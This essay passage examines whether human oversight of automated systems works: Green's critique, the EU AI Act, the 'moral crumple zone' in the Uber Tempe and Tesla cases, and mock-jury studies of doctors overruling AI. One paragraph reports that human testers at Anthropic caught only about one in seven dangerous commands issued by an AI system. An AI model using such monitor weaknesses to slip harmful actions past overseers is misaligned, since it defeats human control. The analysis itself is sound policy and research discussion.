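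Some evidence favours each side. Radiologists working with AI found more cancers in the Swedish trial, so people and machines can work well together in a suitable arrangement. But Anthropic's testers could read dangerous commands on the screen and refuse them, and still stopped only about one in seven, so attention is hard to guarantee even when a company provides everything else. Green's argument is strongest for the government decisions it was written about, such as welfare and policing, where there is often no agreed right answer to test against.

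Both sides want evidence that a particular check works, but they differ about what should happen without it. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not use the system. Under the AI Act, most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and Article 14 does not require them to publish a catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes the difficulty regulators face without a clear standard for when oversight is "effective". Checklists take few resources but may miss a check that fails in practice, while experiments with real overseers take much more.

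Green is right that an untested check should not count in a system's favour. But that is no reason to remove human oversight from the law, because testing would also show which checks are worth keeping. The weakness in the European approach is that a provider might satisfy the rule with a stop button and a training course without ever finding out whether anyone uses the button in time.

### The moral crumple zone

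When a human check on an automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the blame, even though they had little control over the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. Her 2019 paper used Three Mile Island and Air France 447 as examples.

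The legal outcome in Tempe largely fits the description. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody at Uber faced charges, although the NTSB had criticised the company's safety management and its supervision of operators. Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family.

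Still, the operator deserved some of the blame, because looking at a phone was a choice and an attentive person could probably have reduced the harm. If there was an injustice, it was in how the law divided the blame. Uber had chosen to rely on one person's unbroken attention and could have changed that arrangement months earlier, while the operator could only try to perform well within it.

Companies are more likely to bear part of the blame for an error when someone examines the design as well as the last person's action. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million over the $444 billion order and cited the missing limit as a major reason. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver, who was using Autopilot, had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay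 about $243 million, most of it punitive damages.

### Doctors who overrule the machine

Doctors may face blame whichever way they decide. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented to mock jurors. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient. Both shares were higher than when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

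Jurors judged the radiologist differently depending on the AI's finding, although the radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. This is partly reasonable, because a doctor who receives a correct warning has a better chance to avoid the error. But if the AI raises many false alarms, dismissing a correct warning is much less careless than it looks in hindsight. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate. A hospital's record of its system's false-alarm rate could therefore help its doctors in court.

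These were mock trials, and Bettelheim notes that few real precedents exist. The patients had all come to harm, so the cases do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation. An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) did vary the advice. People judged doctors more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to depart from standard care gave doctors no similar protection.

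The human check becomes weaker if doctors expect to be blamed for disagreeing with the AI. A radiologist who is sure that a spot marked by the AI is harmless may still order another scan to be safe, which costs money and worries the patient. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce doctors' legal risk, but many radiologists do not have time to do this.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Disclosure would help doctors decide when to disagree with a product, and help jurors judge whether a doctor was right to disagree. A complete shield would go too far if it also protected doctors who approved every recommendation without reading it, because it would remove one of the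 few reasons to check. It would be fairer to consider whether the doctor had enough time, information and authority to catch the error, and to hold the hospital or the developer responsible for whichever was missing.

New European product liability rules move some of the risk to manufacturers. They treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together caused the injury, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim, so a developer could not reduce a patient's compensation by arguing that a doctor should have caught the software's error. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so if a recruiter wrongly rejects a job applicant on a machine's advice, the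 applicant would have to rely on other laws.
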